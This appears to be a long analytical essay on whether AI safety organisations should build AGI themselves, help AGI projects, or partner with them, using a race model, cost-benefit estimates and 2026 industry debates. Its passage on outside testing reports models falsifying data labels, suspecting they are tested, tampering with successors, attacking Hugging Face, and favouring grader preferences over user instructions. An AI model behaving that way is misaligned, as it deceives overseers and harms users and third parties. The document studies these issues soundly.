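A safety organisation that distrusts an AGI project could try to build AGI first. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the general reason for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which says that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. So if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it is better for somebody careful to do it.

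A careful builder also has some advantages over an outsider. It can study the strongest systems. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. A builder doesn't need anyone's permission to do this, whereas Apollo Research could retrain o3 only because OpenAI agreed. It may also be able to set norms, by showing its rivals and the government that a company can take precautions and still lead. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

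An organisation that takes this route becomes an AGI project itself, and has the same reasons to hurry as everybody else in the race.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what those reasons might lead to. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety slows the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, however careful the losers were.

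When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. The last variable, enmity (*e*), measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep trimming until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

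*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Both would be better off if both took full precautions, because each team's chance of a successful AI would rise from one in four to one in two. But either team could then gain by reducing its precautions slightly, so neither would keep taking full precautions.

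The table starts from this case and adds a safety organisation. Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams alike, so the three rows with a fully careful entrant extend their model. In those rows, the entrant always chooses *s* = 1, and its score includes any head start. For scale, the gap between the best and worst possible capability is 1.

| What the safety organisation does | Safety level of the ordinary teams | Risk of disaster |
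|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0.50 | 50% |
| Enters as a third team and behaves like the others | 0.33 | 67% |
| Enters and takes every precaution | 0.48 | 50% |
| Does the same with a head start of 2/3 | 0.33 | 44% |
| Does the same with a head start of 1 | 0.27 | 29% |
| Joins one of the teams and changes nothing | 0.50 | 50% |
| Joins one of the teams and lowers enmity to 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Persuades the two teams to merge | 1.00 | 0% |

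An entrant that races like everyone else makes matters much worse. A fully careful one makes hardly any difference, because it wins only about 4% of the time and the other two respond to the extra competition by cutting their own safety. Even when a head start lets it win a third of the time, those cuts cancel most of the benefit. A careful entrant makes a large difference only if it starts far ahead.

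Joining a team helps if it lowers enmity, but not by itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. In the table, a modest fall in enmity helps nearly as much as the largest head start.

The result is worse if every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for two teams is 67%. This version is probably the closest to the present, since companies publish their test scores and METR has estimated how fast Anthropic's research is moving.

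More teams usually mean more danger, but a third team can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting (from about 8% to 7% at µ = 3 and *e* = 0.5). Only weak teams cut corners in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The result assumes that the first AI decides everything, so the losers' precautions don't matter, and that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that a system has to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world, so teams would take those precautions even in a fierce race. The model also has no regulator and doesn't track time, so it can't show whether a new team makes the danger arrive sooner.

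The model's most important assumption for this question is that no team ever imitates another. This rules out setting norms, which is the main thing a careful leader hopes to do. The model therefore does not refute the case for competing, but it gives an idea of the harm competing could do if norm-setting fails.

### Conditions for cooperation, and a promise to stop competing

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper written at OpenAI, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined how rivals might escape such a race. They argued that a company is more likely to cooperate on safety if it trusts the others to do so, gains a lot when everyone does, loses little if it is the only careful one, gains little by exploiting the others' care, and loses a lot if nobody is careful.

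Suppose two companies each get a benefit of 3 if both are careful and 1 if neither is, while a careless company facing a careful one gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each company then does better by being careless whatever the other does, so trusting the other gives it no reason to be careful. If the 4 falls to 2, perhaps because a government fines careless companies, a company does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. A safety organisation with no system of its own may be able to give each company that confidence by checking on both. A third competitor would find this much harder, since neither company would want to show its work to a rival.

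OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the race model, this is a promise to merge when the race is most dangerous, which is about the best thing a competitor could do. OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure meant to give it the right incentives.

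The clause's status was uncertain in 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April no longer contain it, but the charter still did in June. Also in April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Somebody who believes this has little reason to help a single project reach AGI first. A safety organisation would be unwise to rely on the clause.

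The clause would have been hard to apply in any case. OpenAI would have had to decide whether a competitor was value-aligned, when it stood to lose its business if it decided yes. It would also have had to estimate the competitor's progress, most of which a closed company keeps private. And if two companies each think they have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, the clause does not settle which of them should step aside.

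OpenCog shows the problem with relying on a project's own forecasts. Its roadmap predicted AGI by 2021, so anyone who still believed it in 2018 could have argued that OpenCog already met the trigger in OpenAI's clause, or would within a year. In fact, OpenCog was nowhere near meeting it. A promise of this kind needs an independent judge and a test that both sides accept beforehand, and OpenAI's clause had neither.

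### Anthropic as the test case

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough. Some of Nolan's interviewees also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. In the race model, this looks like the bad case, in which a team splits in two with some enmity between the halves. The founders were betting that the benefit of their example would outweigh the harm of the split.

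Anthropic has certainly reached the front of the AI race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that it was winning, and its stock market listing in November raised more than $81 billion. This makes the experiment hard to repeat, because no safety charity can raise such sums without selling shares to investors who expect a return.

Amodei defended Anthropic in October 2026 in a long reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. He called the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He said this works far better from the frontier. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including backing California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular, putting strong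 biological safeguards on its models, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

This is decent evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for some precautions. But a race to the top also requires its rivals to follow, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment for its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. So at least one rival does compete on a kind of safety, though it may have had other reasons for this work. The index's reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually dropped their bans on military use. Axios covered the same index under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which describes the opposite of a race to the top.

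Companies seem more willing to copy precautions that would not put them far behind competitors, such as wider testing, than those that could, such as pausing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, once included a promise to pause if necessary. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

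The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* gives the reasoning against pausing alone, which is that a developer that did so would fall behind the others and do little to reduce the overall risk. It also describes the resulting vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and the faster pace becomes a reason to loosen them again. Armstrong and colleagues had already described a nearly identical ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others.

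The argument against pausing alone is fairly good, because in the table above a team that takes every precaution without a head start leaves the risk at about 50%. But the same argument counts against founding a careful competitor at all, unless its example changes what rivals do. Anthropic can still answer that its example leads rivals to adopt the less demanding precautions. That is a smaller benefit than people usually have in mind when they argue for competing, and a funder should expect a competitor to keep its most demanding promises only while it has a comfortable lead.

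Some of Anthropic's former allies have concluded that the experiment failed. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They object to the company warning that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, weakening its scaling policy, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

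More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories include Nate Soares of MIRI and Stephen Casper, who led the Belfer Center study of outside evaluations. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the open-source advocate Thomas Wolf. Verdon presumably doesn't object to Anthropic's speed. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic than of whether a careful competitor makes AI safer.

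Everyone agrees that Anthropic changed its scaling policy, but they disagree about whether the change was justified. Its lobbying record is less clear. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. But the company also shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled this better. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken or kill strong bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight.

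The charge about self-improvement is central to the case for competing. Jasmine Sun of the *New York Times*, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), writes that Anthropic will use the money from its listing to buy computing power and reach self-improvement before its rivals. If Amodei is right that the builder's choices determine the risk, it may be better for Anthropic to get there first, but every rival can make the same argument for itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who did research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September, saying that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety.

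Anthropic has replied to its critics by restating its strategy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to make AI companies compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Amodei conceded more in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. This may be the best evidence so far that a leading company can influence its rivals, although agreeing with an essay is easy and none of their companies has to slow down until a rule requires it. Karpf doubts that the leading company should set the pace.

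In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the race. A funder could apply this standard to any company that aims to be a more careful competitor, by asking how much of its money and political influence goes into ending the race rather than winning it. By that standard, Amodei's call for a slowdown counts in Anthropic's favour, and the draft bill probably counts against it.

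### Competing with an open project

A safety organisation has less to gain from competing with an open-source project, since it can already study the project's system without permission. But competing is easy to start, because the organisation could copy the code and develop a more careful version, called a fork.

The careful version could not easily stay ahead. If it were open too, the original developers could take its improvements and leave out its precautions, so it would never gain the lead that allows more safety work in the race model. If it were closed, it would lose the outside scrutiny that Goertzel and Pitt valued. It would also face the objection to closed development that Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, raised with Axios, which is that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk. Either way,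 the two versions would compete for the same few volunteers.

The Friendly AI team that Yudkowsky hoped to recruit in 2011 would have made SIAI a competitor of OpenCog. The team would have started without a working system or any obvious head start. Competing would also have put the planned consultation with SIAI at risk, since OpenCog's developers might not have wanted to consult a rival.

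## Estimating whether the help does more good than harm

Helping an AGI project avoids adding another competitor to the race, but it can also do harm. Safety methods can make a system more useful, which speeds the project up. A respected organisation's name can help the project raise money and hire. The work can also take people away from outside organisations that need them more.

### Safety methods that make a system more useful

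The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, led the research on an early RLHF paper, according to METR's biography *Paul Christiano*. RLHF was alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), but it also became a standard step in turning a language model into a chatbot that people would pay for. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* discusses whether he regrets inventing the method and whether alignment research always has this double use.

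Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AGI companies, thinks the problem is general. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies to engineer and sell them, and that research into a dangerous ability can give colleagues the idea of building it. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) describes a related worry that, because a company has to align a model to some extent before releasing it, anybody who makes this easier brings the release forward. If the same methods later fail on much more capable systems, they will have sped up the company without making anyone safer. Better-behaved models are also less likely to cause a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to make people pause AI research.

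Halberstadt nevertheless thinks safety-minded people should take these jobs. Leading companies have plenty of excellent applicants, so if one person turns a job down, somebody equally able will take it and the company will not slow down. A commenter called RationalElf replied that if the replacement is just as good, the safety-minded researcher adds nothing by taking the job and should do something else. Halberstadt answered that the replacement would work on whatever gets the current model released, while a safety-minded researcher would choose problems that still matter for later models. This answer is good only for researchers who can choose their problems, and Ellen points out that managers can order employees to do work they never signed up for.

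Another reply is that aligning today's models lets people safely use systems a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that those systems can then speed up alignment research. This helps only if they speed up safety research at least as much as capabilities research.

A safety organisation has an advantage over an employee because it can choose help that does little for the product. Tests for dangerous behaviour, for example, probably add less to a model's usefulness than a new training method does. It was harder to justify helping OpenCog by arguing that someone else would have done the work anyway, because nobody was waiting to replace SIAI's two programmers.

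### A respected name

Ellen calls the second harm "safety-washing". A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win over customers. Jacob Coxon may be an example. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, writes that Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. His job was research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which gives a model most of its abilities. So it seems that Anthropic's good name brought it somebody who made its models more capable. (This is one case, and the source is a personal blog.)

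Outside organisations can add to that good reputation. A reader of Ellen's essay made this point to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists jobs at AGI companies, and compared its listings to a brand partnership. 80,000 Hours is known for wanting people to do good, so when it recommends a company, some of its own good reputation passes to that company.

Another commenter answered that the companies would present themselves as safe anyway, though slightly less effectively. People who join for safety reasons may also act on those reasons later. Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his shares, which someone who had joined for the money presumably would not have done. His announcement drew more than 115 million views, by Antonin's account, and lawmakers began calling for regulation.

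A safety organisation can also say publicly that working with a project does not mean endorsing it. This probably helps with readers who follow the subject closely, but most people will only notice that the two are working together.

### People who leave outside work

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he eventually led a team studying how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team had wanted a thoughtful reader to be able to follow its reasoning without trusting its staff, and then either agree or say where it went wrong. When he left, an organisation outside the AI companies lost one of its most experienced people on questions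 that the public would rather not leave to those companies.

People also move the other way. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and announced that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton doubts that anyone will find the political will to restrain AI development while only the companies can see how far it has progressed. METR can see some of that progress, but mostly because companies have agreed to show it. Some of the most useful outside work therefore depends on partnerships, and a safety organisation that refused all contact with AGI companies could not offer that work to somebody like Benton.

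RationalElf thought METR and the AI policy group Encode were probably adding more safety per person than most companies' alignment teams, and knew both were short of people. This is only one commenter's impression, but if it is right, a safety organisation should be more reluctant to place staff permanently inside a project than to let them work with it from outside.

### An estimate

Let *p* be the chance that the partner project reaches AGI first, and *R* the chance of a catastrophe if nobody helps. If the partner does get there first, the help removes a share *r* of the risk. If somebody else gets there first, the help may still remove a share *q*, because the partner published its lessons and others used them. The help then lowers the risk by

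Gain = *pRr* + (1 − *p*)*Rq*

Suppose the help also brings AGI forward by *t* months, and each month of lost preparation adds *h* to the risk. That raises the risk by

Cost = *th*

and the help does net good if the gain is larger than the cost.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If *R* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.001, the help removes a tenth of a 20% risk, and each lost month adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

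Suppose first that nobody else uses the lessons, so *q* = 0. For a small open project with a 1% chance of reaching AGI first, the gain from helping is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002. The help breaks even if it brings AGI forward by 0.2 months, or about six days. For a leading company with a 30% chance, the gain is 0.006 and the break-even point is six months.

Shared lessons greatly increase the estimated value of helping the small project. If they remove half a percent of the risk elsewhere (*q* = 0.005), they add 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.005, or about 0.001, which is five times the project's direct gain. For the leading company, the same *q* adds only 0.0007, about an eighth of its direct gain. OpenCog's chance of being first is now probably far below 1%, and at one in ten thousand, nearly all the value of helping it would come from lessons that others used.

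Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that competing companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. She adds that these usually lack the practical detail that would make them most useful. An open project could publish that detail, since it has no secrets to protect. But the lessons would also have to work on other people's systems, and a good way to teach ethics to OpenCog, which stores knowledge as explicit logical statements, might not work on a large neural network.

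### How much speed-up a project can afford

The six-day limit applies to *t*, which measures how much sooner anybody reaches AGI, so the project itself can speed up by much more than six days. Speeding up a project that would have finished tenth, for example, does not change when the first AGI arrives. If the help makes a project *s* months faster, and *s* is small, it brings the first AGI forward by about *p* × *s* months on average. With *q* = 0, the gain at the project is also proportional to *p*, so *p* cancels and the project can become *Rr*/*h* = 20 months faster before the help does net harm. This limit is the same for the small project and the leading company, but the approximation gets worse for large speed-ups, because a faster project is also more likely to finish first.

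It fails completely if rivals can copy the improvement, as anyone could with OpenCog's. If an idea in the published code brought the leading companies forward by even a week, the harm would be about 0.00023, which is more than the small project's direct gain. A safety organisation that helps an open project should therefore care most about what other projects will take from that work, and prefer work that teaches them about safety but doesn't help them build faster.

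SIAI's grant to OpenCog apparently paid for no safety work, so *r* and *q* were both close to zero. Any speed-up from the grant was therefore a net loss, though probably a tiny one.

The table shows how much earlier the first AGI can arrive before the help does net harm. Each row changes only what it names.

| Assumption | Small open project (*p* = 0.01) | Leading company (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
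| Starting values, with *q* = 0 | 6 days | 6 months |
| Others use the lessons (*q* = 0.005) | 36 days | 6.7 months |
| The project acts on one finding in seven (*r* = 0.014) | 1 day | 0.8 months |
| Lost time matters more (*h* = 0.006) | 1 day | 1 month |
| The risk is higher (*R* = 0.5) | 15 days | 15 months |
| The risk is higher and *h* rises in proportion | 6 days | 6 months |

The Belfer Center found that companies had publicly documented a response to only 14% of significant findings. The third row uses that figure and the assumption that acting on all the significant findings would remove a tenth of the risk.

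*h* depends on how far extra preparation time would reduce the risk. The starting value suits somebody who thinks that another eleven or twelve years would halve it. Somebody who thinks two years would halve it should use about 0.006, and can then accept only a month's speed-up, even at a leading company.

People disagree widely about *R*. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. In September 2026 Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These forecasts cover different periods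 and outcomes, and they presumably allow for the safety work that people already expect, which *R* does not. Still, 0.2 would not be an unusual value for *R*.

But *R* may matter less to the decision than one would expect from the arguments about it. If each month of preparation removes a fixed share of the risk, *h* rises in proportion to *R* and the break-even point does not move, as the last row shows. People who think AGI is extremely dangerous should then give the same advice about helping as people who think it is mildly dangerous, although they see much more at stake. A believer in Goertzel's "Scary Idea" would put *R* close to 1, but would oppose most help because of *r*. On that view, helping a project without a provably safe design achieves almost nothing, so *r* is close to zero and no speed-up is acceptable.

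Because these uncertainties multiply, if *r* and *h* could each be three times too high or too low, the leading company's break-even point could be anywhere from about three weeks to four and a half years. A director can't use the estimate to decide whether to sign an agreement, but can use it to see which of their guesses need the most work.

### Costs the estimate leaves out

The estimate leaves out the harm from lending a project a good reputation. Suppose a government-imposed pause would halve the 20% risk, and a respected partner's presence makes politicians one percentage point less likely to impose it. That adds 0.001 to the risk, as much as a month of speed-up. This would cancel a sixth of the gain from helping the leading company. It would be five times the direct gain from helping the small project, though politicians are unlikely to notice who is advising a small project.

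The estimate also compares helping with doing nothing, but the staff involved would normally do other work instead. If they could lower the risk by 0.004 from outside, the leading company's break-even point would fall from six months to two.

Replacement can also make helping look better. If the help brings AGI forward by nine months, the resulting loss of 0.009 outweighs the leading company's gain of 0.006. But if another helper would have caused the same speed-up and achieved half as much for safety, stepping in adds no further loss and gains 0.003. Halberstadt's case for taking the job depends on something like this. This is more plausible for a researcher with many rivals for the post than for METR, whose independent findings a company cannot easily get from a new employee.

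### The debate over working for AGI companies

People have mostly argued about these questions in connection with jobs at AGI companies. Ellen's essay firmly opposes taking such jobs. Ellen argues that engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and that safety researchers can't invent general methods of containing them fast enough to catch up. That amounts to an *r* near zero, a positive speed-up, and a large harm from lending the companies credibility. Ellen cares a good deal about credibility and would prefer "less talented sketchy-looking people" to join the companies, because an entire community that stopped endorsing such jobs would show the public that something was wrong.

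80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at a leading company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. It thought that a leading but careful project could do enormous good, and that many roles at the companies mainly reduce risk. However, it advised great care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. It had removed one job Ellen complained about, a software engineering post that looked more focused on capabilities than when 80,000 Hours first listed it.

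The two sides also disagree about the sign of *h*. 80,000 Hours guessed that slower progress is better, all else equal, but saw a possible exception. If computing power keeps growing during a delay, AGI might arrive later but then develop faster and more dangerously. In that case, speeding up AGI would reduce risk. Ellen objected that computing power grows largely because AGI companies keep buying chips. This objection is strong because faster progress gives those companies more money and more reason to buy chips.

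Ellen wanted employees to expose what their companies were doing, but at the time she knew of no safety researcher at an AGI company who had decided to do so. A commenter expected these researchers to come forward once the danger was real. Coxon's resignation somewhat supports the commenter's view, though he had worked on capabilities. It also supports Halberstadt's point that resigning in protest has far more influence than saying one could have had the job but refused it.

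In a letter of 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked more people to resign (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the claims that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and that each company must reach it before its rivals. He admitted that he had himself ignored warnings for years because he loved his work.

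Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but it lacked time and people. He therefore has an interest in the answer. LawZero also gives people who leave somewhere to go, which makes leaving more worthwhile. His argument is weaker where it moves from what the companies do to what an individual should do. Safety teams may have failed to slow the race enough, but it could still be worse without them.

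Three weeks later, the widely read blogger Scott Alexander argued against mass resignations in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do and that their employees should quit. Alexander supports working for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, in case nobody achieves one. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can, then pause together just short of superintelligence. They use their lead to do alignment research with their very advanced models, and release the result just before less careful rivals catch up. This plan needs good alignment teams inside those companies, and resignations would weaken them.

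Alexander's plan implies that *h* is not constant, because a month of research with a nearly superintelligent model may be worth many ordinary months. But the lead has to be long enough to do that research. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects it to end up with less than a month's lead. If the race for that month brought AGI forward by a year, the month would have to be worth more than twelve ordinary ones to make up for the lost year.

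Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, agrees that a fallback is worth having, but thinks that advancing capabilities uses up time and that people who quit while raising the alarm plainly have an effect. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects reasonable versions of the "stop and speak out" strategy to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Plan C amounts to openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who think they are the good guys accelerate to stay ahead of the bad guys. He would judge a strategy by what happens if everyone adopts it. Plan C does poorly on that test because every company can believe it is the careful one and hurry, which leads to the outcome in the race model.

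*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes another option, between resigning and racing, in which a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts training again if nobody else pauses. Safety researchers who had stayed would be useful to such a company.

Christiano made the clearest recent case for helping from inside when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, where he would serve on the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he says that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, and that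 people should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

Unlike RLHF, Christiano's kind of help could slow development. His statement lists slowing down among the things a company can do alone, and if an overseer persuades OpenAI to do so, the speed-up *t* becomes negative, which counts as a gain. It is too early to know whether he will succeed. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, but they did so after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. Joining the board has not stopped Christiano from criticising the companies. Constantin reported that in November he said of their work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

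A safety researcher has less reason to join an open-source project than a closed one, and less to lose by leaving. Bengio counts access as a real reason to stay, but anyone who downloads the code gets most of that access, and a former member can still read the code and suggest changes. A researcher inside an open project also has less power to slow the work down. OpenAI's leaders can halt a training run and keep the unfinished model private, whereas if OpenCog's developers agreed to stop, anyone who disagreed could continue from the last published version.

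## Choosing the form of partnership and its terms

A safety organisation that expects its help to do more good than harm still has to decide how closely to work with the project. Working closely usually gives the organisation more information and influence. It also gives the project more say over what the organisation publishes, and makes it harder for outsiders to tell whose interests the organisation serves.

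### From public comment to a board seat

The most distant option is public comment, which hardly counts as a partnership. The organisation reads what the project has published and writes what it thinks. It needs no permission and loses little if the developers take offence. However, it may not know much about a closed company's work, since such a company publishes little about how it trains and uses its models. An open project publishes most of what a commentator needs, and its developers may well reply, as OpenCog's did to Louie.

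Developers can discuss a weakness more frankly in private, and fix it without embarrassment. But a private adviser gives up public pressure and may never learn whether the advice mattered. AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the findings to the company's leaders. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy when the assessment arrived. That may well be true, but AIWI can't tell a funder how much of the revision its assessment caused. An adviser could partly avoid this by agreeing beforehand to publish the advice after, say, six months.

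Testing a finished system gives the organisation its own findings to report, though they sometimes establish little. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* includes a record of its tests for AI companies. Apollo had a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41–51% of samples, however, Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

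A company can still mention such a test when it launches the model, and hurried readers may take that as approval. A tester therefore needs the right to decline. Apollo used this right in February 2026, when it gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

More time would help, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version has deeper problems. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and what it does when one misbehaves, which nobody can learn from the model alone. Apollo's example is a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

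Joint research can change how a project trains its models, as Apollo and OpenAI's work on anti-scheming training did. Their later work found that as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to prefer over what users or OpenAI's leaders have asked for. The drawback of joint research is that a partner who helps design a training method is no longer a neutral judge of it.

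An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the project for a period, with some of an employee's access. This lets the assessor examine training records, monitoring and the company's own use of its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that companies start with how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would also learn secrets they could not publish, and would depend on the company's goodwill from day to day.

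The closest form is funding in return for a seat on the board, such as Open Philanthropy once had at OpenAI. A director can vote to delay a release, which no evaluator can do. But directors share responsibility for what the project does, so their organisation can hardly offer the public an impartial assessment of it. SIAI paid for OpenCog's programmers without getting a vote of this kind. In a small open-source project, the board, if there is one, may matter less than the maintainers, who can approve changes to the main version of the code. A funder who wants influence there should ask for a say in those approvals.

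A reasonable rule is to choose the most distant form of partnership that can answer the organisation's question. An organisation can test weights that anyone can download without embedding staff in the project that built them. It needs more access to learn whether a closed company's training rewards deception, because the evidence is in private records.

### The September pledges and the November agreements

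In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Altman's phrase, "employee-like access", could be interpreted in many ways. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedding evaluators.

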